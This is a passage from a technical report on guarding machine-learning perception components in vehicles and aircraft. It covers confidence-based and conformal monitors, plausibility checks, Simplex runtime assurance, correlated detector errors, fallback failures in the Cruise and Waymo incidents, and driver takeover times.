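| None | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% | 680 |
| 30% | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% | 2,535 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 4,520 |

An ideal score would let the system reject the 500 wrong outputs and keep the other 9,500. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, proposes two ratios to measure how close a real classifier comes to this ideal: the share of errors that the system rejects and the share of rejected outputs that were wrong. In the 10% row, these are 64% and 32%.

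Only the order of the scores matters when rejecting outputs below a threshold. A model can be badly overconfident and still work well, as long as its wrong outputs score lower than its correct ones. In the table, raising the rejection rate from 30% to 50% discards another 1,985 correct outputs but only 15 more errors, because the remaining errors have high scores.

Confidence can be higher on unfamiliar data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests for medical imaging, includes a classifier that identifies surgical instruments. When the classifier predicted a grasper (a tool for holding tissue), its average confidence was 79% on familiar data and 94% on images from a different collection. Monitors that relied on the classifier's output scores had an average area under the curve of 0.34 on that collection, which is worse than chance, so a threshold on those scores would have tended to reject the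 familiar images first.

Li and colleagues found a less extreme version of this across 14 image classifiers. Confidence-based monitors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They also gave low scores to some ordinary images, such as those with two reasonable labels because they show two objects.

Confidence, measured as the largest softmax value, is still hard to beat for finding wrong outputs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that detectors designed for unfamiliar images consistently do worse at this. But confidence is a single number, so it misses most small changes in a network's features. One network in the paper describes each image with 768 features. For any given image, a small change in those features affects the confidence score in one direction, and small changes in the 767 directions at right angles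 to it have practically no effect.

Their own monitor recovers some of this information. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and the confidence score already reflects them. It then measures how far the image is, in the remaining directions, from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with the confidence score. The combined score was at least as good as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unusual images. The gains can be small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points in area under the curve for two versions of the same network.

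Some monitors estimate uncertainty by comparing several models, or several runs of one model with random parts switched off, and treating disagreement as a warning. Disagreement is a good sign of too little training data, but it isn't a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that an uncertainty estimate of this general type got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as training data increased. More data leaves less room for disagreement, even on inputs that resemble nothing in the data.

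### Conformal prediction

The thresholds described so far come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by setting the threshold from cases with known answers. In the split version, the team keeps these calibration cases separate from the training data.

Suppose a classifier labels each region of a camera image as "stop sign", "other sign" or "no sign", and gives each label a probability. The team collects 999 calibration cases. For each one it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high score means that the classifier did badly. For an error target α and n calibration cases, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where:

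k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990

The brackets mean rounding up. If the 990th smallest score is 0.93, then for each new case the system keeps every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.07. If only "stop sign" remains, the system can accept that label. If the classifier gives "stop sign" 0.60 and "no sign" 0.38, both remain, and the monitor signals that the output is ambiguous.

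If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 999 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. The set of remaining labels therefore includes the true one 99% of the time, a proportion called the coverage. This holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will often leave all three labels in the set.

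The guaranteed 1% error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 999 cases, the error rate for a given set will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.6%. The 1% is also an average over all cases, including those with several labels left. If the system accepts only the 80% of cases with a single label, and all the failures are among them, the error rate on accepted cases is 1.25%.

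Coverage can also vary a lot between conditions. If fog makes up 5% of cases, the overall figure could come from 99.9% coverage in clear weather and about 82% in fog:

0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 82% ≈ 99%

The set would then omit the true label in nearly one in five fog cases, while the overall guarantee still held. If fog later made up 20% of cases and nothing else changed, overall coverage would fall to about 96%.

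A team can fix this by setting a separate threshold for fog. A 1% target requires at least 99 foggy cases, but only about 50 of the 999 cases would be foggy. With exactly 99, the threshold would be the highest score in the sample. A target of 1 in 2,700, the limit derived earlier for missed stop signs, requires at least 2,699 cases in each condition. The National Academies say that calibration generally needs comparatively little data, but that the data must match what the system encounters after deployment as closely as possible. They also mention methods that adjust the calibration during operation as conditions change, which usually need correct labels for some of the new cases.

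### Plausibility checks

A detector assigns confidence scores only to its detections, so the scores are of little use when it misses a sign. The system needs another source of information to indicate that a sign should be there.

A system can check its detector's output against earlier frames. A car travelling at 20 m/s and processing 10 frames a second moves 2 metres between frames. If the detector places a sign 60 metres away in one frame, it should place the sign about 58 metres away in the next. If it instead reports no sign, or places the sign 40 metres away, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Dario and colleagues describe monitors of this type, which flag objects that vanish or change label between frames. These monitors can't catch a sign that the detector misses in every frame.

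The system can also check an object's physical size. A stop sign 75 cm wide takes up about 1.1° of the camera's view at 40 metres. Suppose the detector reports a stop sign that takes up 4.3°, and a laser scanner measures its distance as 40 metres. The object is then 3 metres wide and is more likely to be a picture on an advertising board. This check can remove false detections, but it can't find signs that the detector missed.

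A map can reveal road signs that the detector misses, even if the detector never reports anything. Zoppi and colleagues give the example of a car that consults GPS data when its sign classifier is uncertain. Consulting the map at every junction would also reveal signs that the classifier missed while confident. If the map is out of date, the check misses new signs and raises false alarms for signs that have been removed.

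### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the model, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic ones of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the model missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was below 0.7.

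The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits of a normal approach, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4° of its line. The novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected images with extreme values. The model-error monitor applied the box method described above to the detector's internal values. The system rejected an image if any active monitor did.

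The first two columns of figures below are the published results, as shares of all images. The last two follow from them by arithmetic:

| Active monitors | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Rejected in total | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
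| ODD and model error | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The share of images with an undetected error fell from 20.2% to 10.5% with all three monitors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but they warn that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

The last column is less encouraging. When the system accepted an image, the model was still wrong 17.7% of the time. Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41%. The model-error monitor caught the most errors for the number of images it rejected. The ODD monitor did hardly better than chance, although it has another purpose: to keep the system out of conditions for which nobody has made any claims.

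The researchers also corrupted the test images with noise, fog, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. The novelty monitor caught far more errors on these images, often by rejecting nearly every image. At the medium level of defocus blur, it rejected every image and so caught every error. At the medium level of frosted blur, it rejected 19% of images but caught only about 16% of the errors, presumably because this blur has less effect on the four properties the monitor measures.

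The model-error monitor did worst under heavy noise, where the model got 82% of images wrong and the monitor caught about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. Another likely reason is that this monitor checks the boxes the detector has drawn, and there is no box when the detector misses a runway.

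These monitors are deliberately simple, and the detector is much less accurate than a real landing system would need. Better monitors would probably give better figures. The results still show why a team should compare a monitor with random rejection, since any monitor can reduce undetected errors by rejecting more often.

### False alarms

As a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false, because there are fewer real errors to find. Suppose a model makes 1 error in 10,000 outputs, and its monitor catches 95% of errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct outputs. In a million outputs there are 100 errors and 999,900 correct outputs. The monitor catches 95 of the errors and raises 9,999 false alarms, so 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106.

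Catching more errors would hardly change this. Even a monitor that caught all 100 errors would have only 1 real alarm in 101. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%.

Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms a lot. If a second monitor has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, both raise a false alarm on only 1 correct output in 10,000. Nearly half of the joint alarms are real, but the pair catches only 90% of errors. If the system responds to an alarm from either monitor, the pair catches 99.75% of errors, but only about 1 alarm in 200 is real. Real monitors are rarely independent, so both the benefits and the drawbacks of combining them are usually smaller.

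A false alarm can cause harm as well as delay when the fallback is not completely safe. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. The event chain in the first section does not include this risk.

The risk of using the fallback can outweigh the benefit of a monitor. This example assumes that every uncaught error leads to a hazard, and that the fallback causes an equally serious hazard 1 time in 100, whether or not the alarm was real. Without the monitor, a million outputs cause 100 hazards. With it, they cause about 106, of which 5 come from missed errors and about 101 from the 10,094 uses of the fallback, so the system is slightly safer without the monitor. If the fallback causes a hazard only 1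 time in 1,000, the total with the monitor falls to about 15.

On these assumptions, the system should use the fallback only when the model is more likely to be wrong than the fallback is to cause a hazard. The right alarm threshold therefore depends on the fallback as well as the model. Zoppi and colleagues note that a railway system can respond to repeated missing outputs by stopping in a safe state, while an aircraft has to keep flying without them. A threshold that works well on a train could trigger far too many alarms in an aircraft, even with the same model and monitor.

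## What should take over when the model cannot be trusted?

The fallback should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and it has to take over while it can still prevent the hazard. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 43 metres for an emergency stop, so if a monitor detects that the model missed a stop sign when the car is only 20 metres from it, the car can't stop in time. An unverified model is a poor fallback because it may take the wrong action even if it takes over in time.

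The best-known design that meets both conditions is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) proposed under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision rule. One controller, which would be the learned component, performs well but is too complex to verify. The other is simpler and does less, but engineers have verified it. The decision rule leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still recover, and switches just before recovery would become impossible. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes this as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. The general name for architectures of this type is runtime assurance.

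Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with programs that sort a list. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. The system uses the result if the fast program finishes in time and the result passes the check. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

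This works because it is easy to tell whether a list is in order. Since it is much harder to tell whether a steering command is correct, Sha's rule checks where the command would lead. It rejects commands that might take the system outside the region in which the simple controller can keep it stable, and accepts the rest. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within limits that the older laws can handle.

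Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design assumes could happen. A neural network could violate the timing requirement by taking too much of a shared processor's time, even if its predictions are all correct.

### How long can the switch wait?

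If a car travels at speed v, its brakes take t seconds to act, and it then slows at a constant deceleration a, it stops in a distance of vt + v²/2a. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 m/s², that gives:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

If the car learns of a stop sign at 80 metres, it has 36.7 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.8 seconds. The complex controller can stay in charge for that long before the fallback has to act. With firm braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 76.7 metres, which leaves only 0.17 seconds. Here is the time left to decide at other speeds, again starting from 80 metres:

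| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 3.6 s | 2.3 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.8 s | 0.17 s |
| 25 m/s | 0.6 s | None |

A car that may drive in the rain needs a rule based on the braking it can achieve in the rain. Planning for harder braking gives the monitor 1.8 seconds, or 18 camera frames, to gather evidence, and more evidence means fewer false alarms. But the rule then works only if the road provides enough grip. If the car waits until 43 metres and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², it crosses the stop line at 11.5 m/s, or about 26 mph.

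The half-second delay also affects the detection requirement from earlier in the report. A car that decides after six frames, 70 metres from the sign, is only 60 metres away when the brakes act. It has to brake at 3.3 m/s², slightly harder than the design allows. Lowering the top speed from 20 to 19 m/s corrects this.

The rule also has to allow for whatever the complex controller could do before the next check. Suppose the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the controller could accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car could be 2 metres closer and travelling at 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 44.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to happen at about 46 metres rather than 43.

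### Why perception is harder to guard than control

All of these calculations need the distance to the sign, which the car doesn't have if its detector missed the sign. A monitor for a perception model therefore needs its own way to detect what is on the road, and the method must be simple enough to verify. This makes it harder to build than a monitor for a controller, which can check each command against the car's position and speed, taken as given.

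*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which backs up a learned obstacle detector with a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm that uses no machine learning. Analysis guarantees that the scanner and algorithm together will detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm.

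That guarantee sets a maximum safe speed once someone has chosen the smallest obstacle the car must not hit. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 20 cm. The scanner is then certain to detect an obstacle 60 cm high from up to 40 metres away. With the half-second delay and hard braking, the car can stop in that distance from about 19 m/s. The scanner is certain to detect an obstacle 40 cm high only within 20 metres, which limits the car to about 13 m/s.

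The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It would not help with a missed stop sign, where the danger is failing to stop rather than hitting the sign. An up-to-date map of stop signs could fill this gap.

Perception Simplex is also very cautious. It can respond only with a full stop, and it treats every obstacle in view as if it were in the vehicle's path, so a parked car in the next lane can bring the vehicle to a halt.

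### Letting the monitor use the model's outputs

The monitor could ignore the parked car if it had the lane positions, but the lane detector is also a learned component. Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards exclude unverifiable outputs like the detector's from the safety layer, then work out when an exception would be safe.

For Bansal and colleagues, the outputs a monitor may use depend on how data flows through the system. The obstacle detector's monitor may use the output of another component, such as the lane detector, if no data flows between that component and the obstacle detector in either direction, even indirectly. It may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, since an error there could corrupt the detector and its monitor together. It also may not use components that take the obstacle detector's output, because these would create a loop that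 the paper's analysis doesn't cover.

Under this rule, they prove that if the obstacle detector is wrong and the lane detector is right, the error cannot reach the part of the system that plans the car's movements. Perception Simplex gives the same guarantee. Neither design guarantees anything if both detectors are wrong, but it is possible to compare their risks. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the planner fail, f₂ the probability that an obstacle error does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error corrupts the monitor. The last column uses made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5:

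| Design | Probability of failure when both detectors are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned components alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 90% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 70% |

The added risk depends on f₃ and on how often both detectors are wrong at the same time. Bansal and colleagues describe this risk as marginal, but their proof does not address how often these joint errors occur. They define two components as independent if no data flows between them, but the components' errors can still have a common cause. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so a low sun could cause errors in both.

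For that reason, the assumption that lane detection is correct matters more than Bansal and colleagues suggest. They compare it to the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car that can't find its lane is unsafe whatever its monitor does. That is fair for drifting into oncoming traffic, but suppose both detectors are wrong and a stationary lorry is ahead. Perception Simplex would brake for the lorry, whereas the new design might place the lorry in the next lane and only ease off the accelerator. The paper's claim that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex is therefore hard to reconcile with the formulas above.

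The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that no sensor has failed. It still holds for a vehicle moving away, because that only gives the car more room, but not for a pedestrian crossing the road.

The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from a run without one. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone hit it in all 10 runs, and neither Simplex design hit it in any. With the obstacle near the edge of the next lane, no design hit it, but they differed in how often the car completed its route:

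| Design | Routes completed, obstacle near the edge of the next lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Using the lane detector removed most of the needless stops. The ten runs without a collision add little evidence of safety, since even if they are independent, they support only a collision rate below about 26%. The case for safety depends on the proof and its assumptions.

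The monitor can also send the planner the obstacle's location and request a new plan instead of stopping the car at once. It checks the new plan before the car follows it, and if that plan is unsafe too, the fallback applies the brakes. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way, because the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the car had to brake. The simulator used for the main tests had no planner that could accept such information, so nobody has yet tested the complete design in one system.

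### Would a second model do instead?

Another option is to add a second detector, trained separately, and have the car stop if either one detects a sign. Engineers have long used this kind of diversity. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls it a protection against uncertainty and gives aircraft control systems and nuclear plants as examples.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questions whether diversity makes software more robust. According to Foo's slides on the paper, splitting a development budget between versions can make a system more or less reliable, and a simple, reliable core matters most. Suppose, for example, that a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, and that the whole budget buys one program with a 10% chance of failing during a mission. Three programs built with a third of the budget each would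 each have a 27% chance of failing. If they vote on each output and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is 18%, so the single program is better. If the single program had a 0.1% chance of failing, the three voting programs would be about 37 times less likely to fail than it, but only if their failures were independent.

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, described earlier, failures were not independent. Students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs separately from the same specification, yet more than one program failed on 1,255 of the test inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs.

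The same thing can greatly reduce the benefit of a second detector. If each detector misses a fraction p of signs and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a sign with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For two detectors that each miss 1 sign in 1,000:

| Correlation between misses | Signs that both miss | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
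| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

When misses are rare, the correlation is roughly the share of one detector's misses that the other also makes. So if the second detector misses even a tenth of the signs that the first misses, adding it reduces misses only tenfold. That may still justify the cost of a second detector, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint misses by a factor of 100.

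Different learned models can make strongly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two language models both got a test question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A system that raises an alarm when two models disagree can therefore miss many of their shared errors. The 60% figure doesn't transfer to stop-sign detectors, and it isn't the ρ in the table because it covers only cases in which both models were wrong.

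A team can estimate how much its own detectors' failures overlap by running both on the same signs and counting the signs that both miss. Measuring how often they agree is not enough, since two detectors can agree on 99.9% of signs and still miss the same ones. If the overlap is large, a source of information that works differently, such as a map or a laser scanner, will probably help more than a third camera model.

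### When stopping is dangerous

Crenshaw added a Simplex design to a laboratory testbed in which small cars had been colliding because a vision system located them incorrectly. The vision system now outputs a confidence estimate for each location, and the cars stop if their locations are too uncertain. Stopping is a good fallback in a laboratory, where every car is part of the same experiment, but on a public road other people have to respond to the stopped car.

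In standards for automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. This usually means standing still, preferably out of traffic. But the car has to move to get out of traffic, and moving is safe only if the car can detect what is around it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove forward about 6 metres, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman underneath it. She was seriously injured but survived. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had her lower legs in view but that the software did not classify or track her after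 the impact.

The fallback relied on the assumption that after a minor collision, a car is safer at the side of the road than in the lane, which is often true. But it also relied on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where that person or object was now. A car's sensors are least able to detect a person underneath it. The manoeuvre meant to make the car safe therefore depended on perception when there was good reason to doubt it.

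In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The change makes sense because staying put unnecessarily after a minor scrape blocks a lane, while moving with someone under the car can kill them. However, this fallback depends on someone coming to help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. About 1,000 Waymo driverless taxis were operating in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some of them in the middle of junctions (Fortune, 2025).

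According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a member of staff that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) adds that the car waits for an answer, which usually comes soon.

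Some lights were out by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.) After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

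The delays affected people who had no connection with Waymo. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, reports that one stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. City records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of their time on these calls on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

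The fallback depended on a person answering soon, and therefore on only a few cars needing help at once. A power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time. The failures are correlated, as they were with the two detectors, but here they overload the people who provide the fallback.

A rough calculation shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote staff, who take 30 seconds over each request and can therefore answer 20 a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes about 7 requests a minute, so waits are short. Now suppose that, during a power cut, each car needs an answer after every 5 minutes of driving. The staff can then keep only 100 cars moving at any time. The other 700 stand still, each waiting about 35 minutes for an answer.

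Doubling the staff would leave about 600 cars standing. Reducing the number of requests would help much more. If the cars knew about the power cut and asked only once an hour, the original ten people could answer all of them. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car. But most of the changes it has announced follow the same logic. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner. SFCTA also reports more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

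Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. The assumption behind them was probably true at first and became false as the fleet grew, without any change in the cars' software. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor intervened. Smart Cities Dive reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, called the December failure "entirely foreseeable".

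Waymo's changes address power cuts better than other disasters. An earthquake could lower the driving software's confidence for many reasons besides dark traffic signals, and could also cut the phone networks the cars use to request help. Axios reports that the December power cut disrupted mobile networks too. San Francisco's agencies have asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and exercises to test them.

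### Degraded modes

Many problems don't require a car to stop. In a degraded mode, a system continues with less speed, less function or a smaller operational design domain (ODD). Fail-operational design usually means this in practice, and it can be safer than stopping, provided the remaining parts can do the reduced task.

For the stop-sign car, the most useful thing to reduce is speed. Suppose haze lowers the distance at which the car first reliably detects a sign. It still needs half a second to collect six frames and another half-second before the brakes act, and it should not brake harder than 3 m/s². Its top speed is then the value of v for which v + v²/6 equals the detection distance:

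| Detection distance | Top speed |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 19 m/s (43 mph) |
| 50 m | 15 m/s (33 mph) |
| 30 m | 11 m/s (24 mph) |

A driver in fog similarly judges by eye how much to slow down. The car needs a measurement of how far its detector can currently be trusted, which is hard to get from the detector itself. A separate visibility sensor could provide one if the team had tested the detector at each level of visibility. The car's speed also needs a lower limit, since a car doing 24 mph on a fast road may be in more danger from the traffic behind it than from a missed sign.

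A degraded mode can also prevent every collision and still leave the car in the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner sometimes gave faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area, which on a real street might be the scene of a fire. A Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving risks detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its 108 missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73% and cut entries into restricted areas from 31% of missions to 15%. The fallback was to slow down and keep to the lane, which did not help if the car was already in a lane that led somewhere it should not go.

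Designers therefore need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them. For the stop-sign car, they might look like this:

| Situation | Response | What the response relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows a stop sign that the detector hasn't reported | Stop at the line, then proceed | An up-to-date map and an accurate position |
| Haze shortens the detection distance | Lower the top speed | A separate measurement of visibility |
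| The camera fails | Pull over slowly | A laser scanner and map that work without the camera |
| The car has hit something it can't identify | Stay still and call for help | Somebody who answers |
| Many cars ask for help at once | Keep other cars out of the area and park those already in it | An alert that comes before the queue builds up |

The last row is the fleet operator's responsibility, because no single car can detect that the others are also requesting help. The response also has to start early. Most of the city's reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, probably in part because its cars still had to cross dark junctions to get off the streets.

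## Can a human operator be the fallback?

A person can be a good fallback if they have minutes to work out what is wrong, an alarm alerts them to the problem, and they regularly do the job by hand. People often fail to catch an error within seconds when no alarm sounds and nothing has gone wrong for hours.

A design that relies on a human operator makes at least four performance assumptions, and each needs evidence just as the detector's miss rate does:

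| Assumption about the person | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Notices the problem in time | Response times to realistic failures, including failures without an alarm |
| Understands what is happening | Correct choices in situations the person has not rehearsed |
| Has the authority and means to act | Controls that work in every mode, and rules that let the person use them |
| Still has the skill | Performance without the model, before its introduction and regularly afterwards |

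If each of the four assumptions holds 95% of the time when the ones above it hold, the person succeeds only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. The fallback in the first section's stop-sign example failed 1% of the time. For the person to match that, each assumption would have to hold about 99.75% of the time.

Authority and means are the easiest to check in advance, but designers still overlook them. The Warsaw crew, for example, could not override the braking logic. The other three depend on how people change once they monitor an automated system.

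### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, described that change in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before learned components were common. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

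Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something is probably also wrong with the process, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

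Taking over also requires understanding the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

Operators also have trouble monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a detector can miss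 a stop sign without giving any warning.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they need human help least often and their operators get the least practice. She also noted a concern that the plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. She based her argument on other people's experiments and gave no failure rate that a designer could use in a safety calculation.

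### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have extensively measured takeover time, the time a driver needs to resume control after the car asks for it, which is one part of the problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, reports that mean takeover time ranges from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averages 2.72 seconds. It also cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, where the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers.

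In the previous section, a car that registered a stop sign at 80 metres had 1.8 seconds before it had to brake hard. If it instead signalled the driver to take over, and the driver took 2.72 seconds to do so, the car would cross the stop line at about 33 mph.

A mean is also a poor guide to how long slow drivers take. Suppose takeover times follow a skewed distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a mean of 2.8 (lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.5). A warning of 2.5 seconds is too short for half of all takeovers. To fail only 1% of the time, the system must give about 8 seconds' warning, and to fail only 1 time in 1,000, it must give nearly 12.

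Recent experiments vary the length of the warning and what the driver is doing when it comes. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) analysed 37 people in a driving simulator who were shown a countdown and asked to take over 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds before roadworks, with drivers who were watching the road, reading a book or doing other tasks. It cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. If so, lengthening the warning from 4 to 10 seconds would make drivers 1.2 to 1.8 seconds slower to take over but leave them more than 4 extra seconds to steer or brake.

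*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task and had each participant take control of the vehicle nine times. *When Context Dominates* (2026) similarly combined different types of hazard with different secondary tasks for the driver. Unlike an overall average, designs like these can show which circumstances slow people down.

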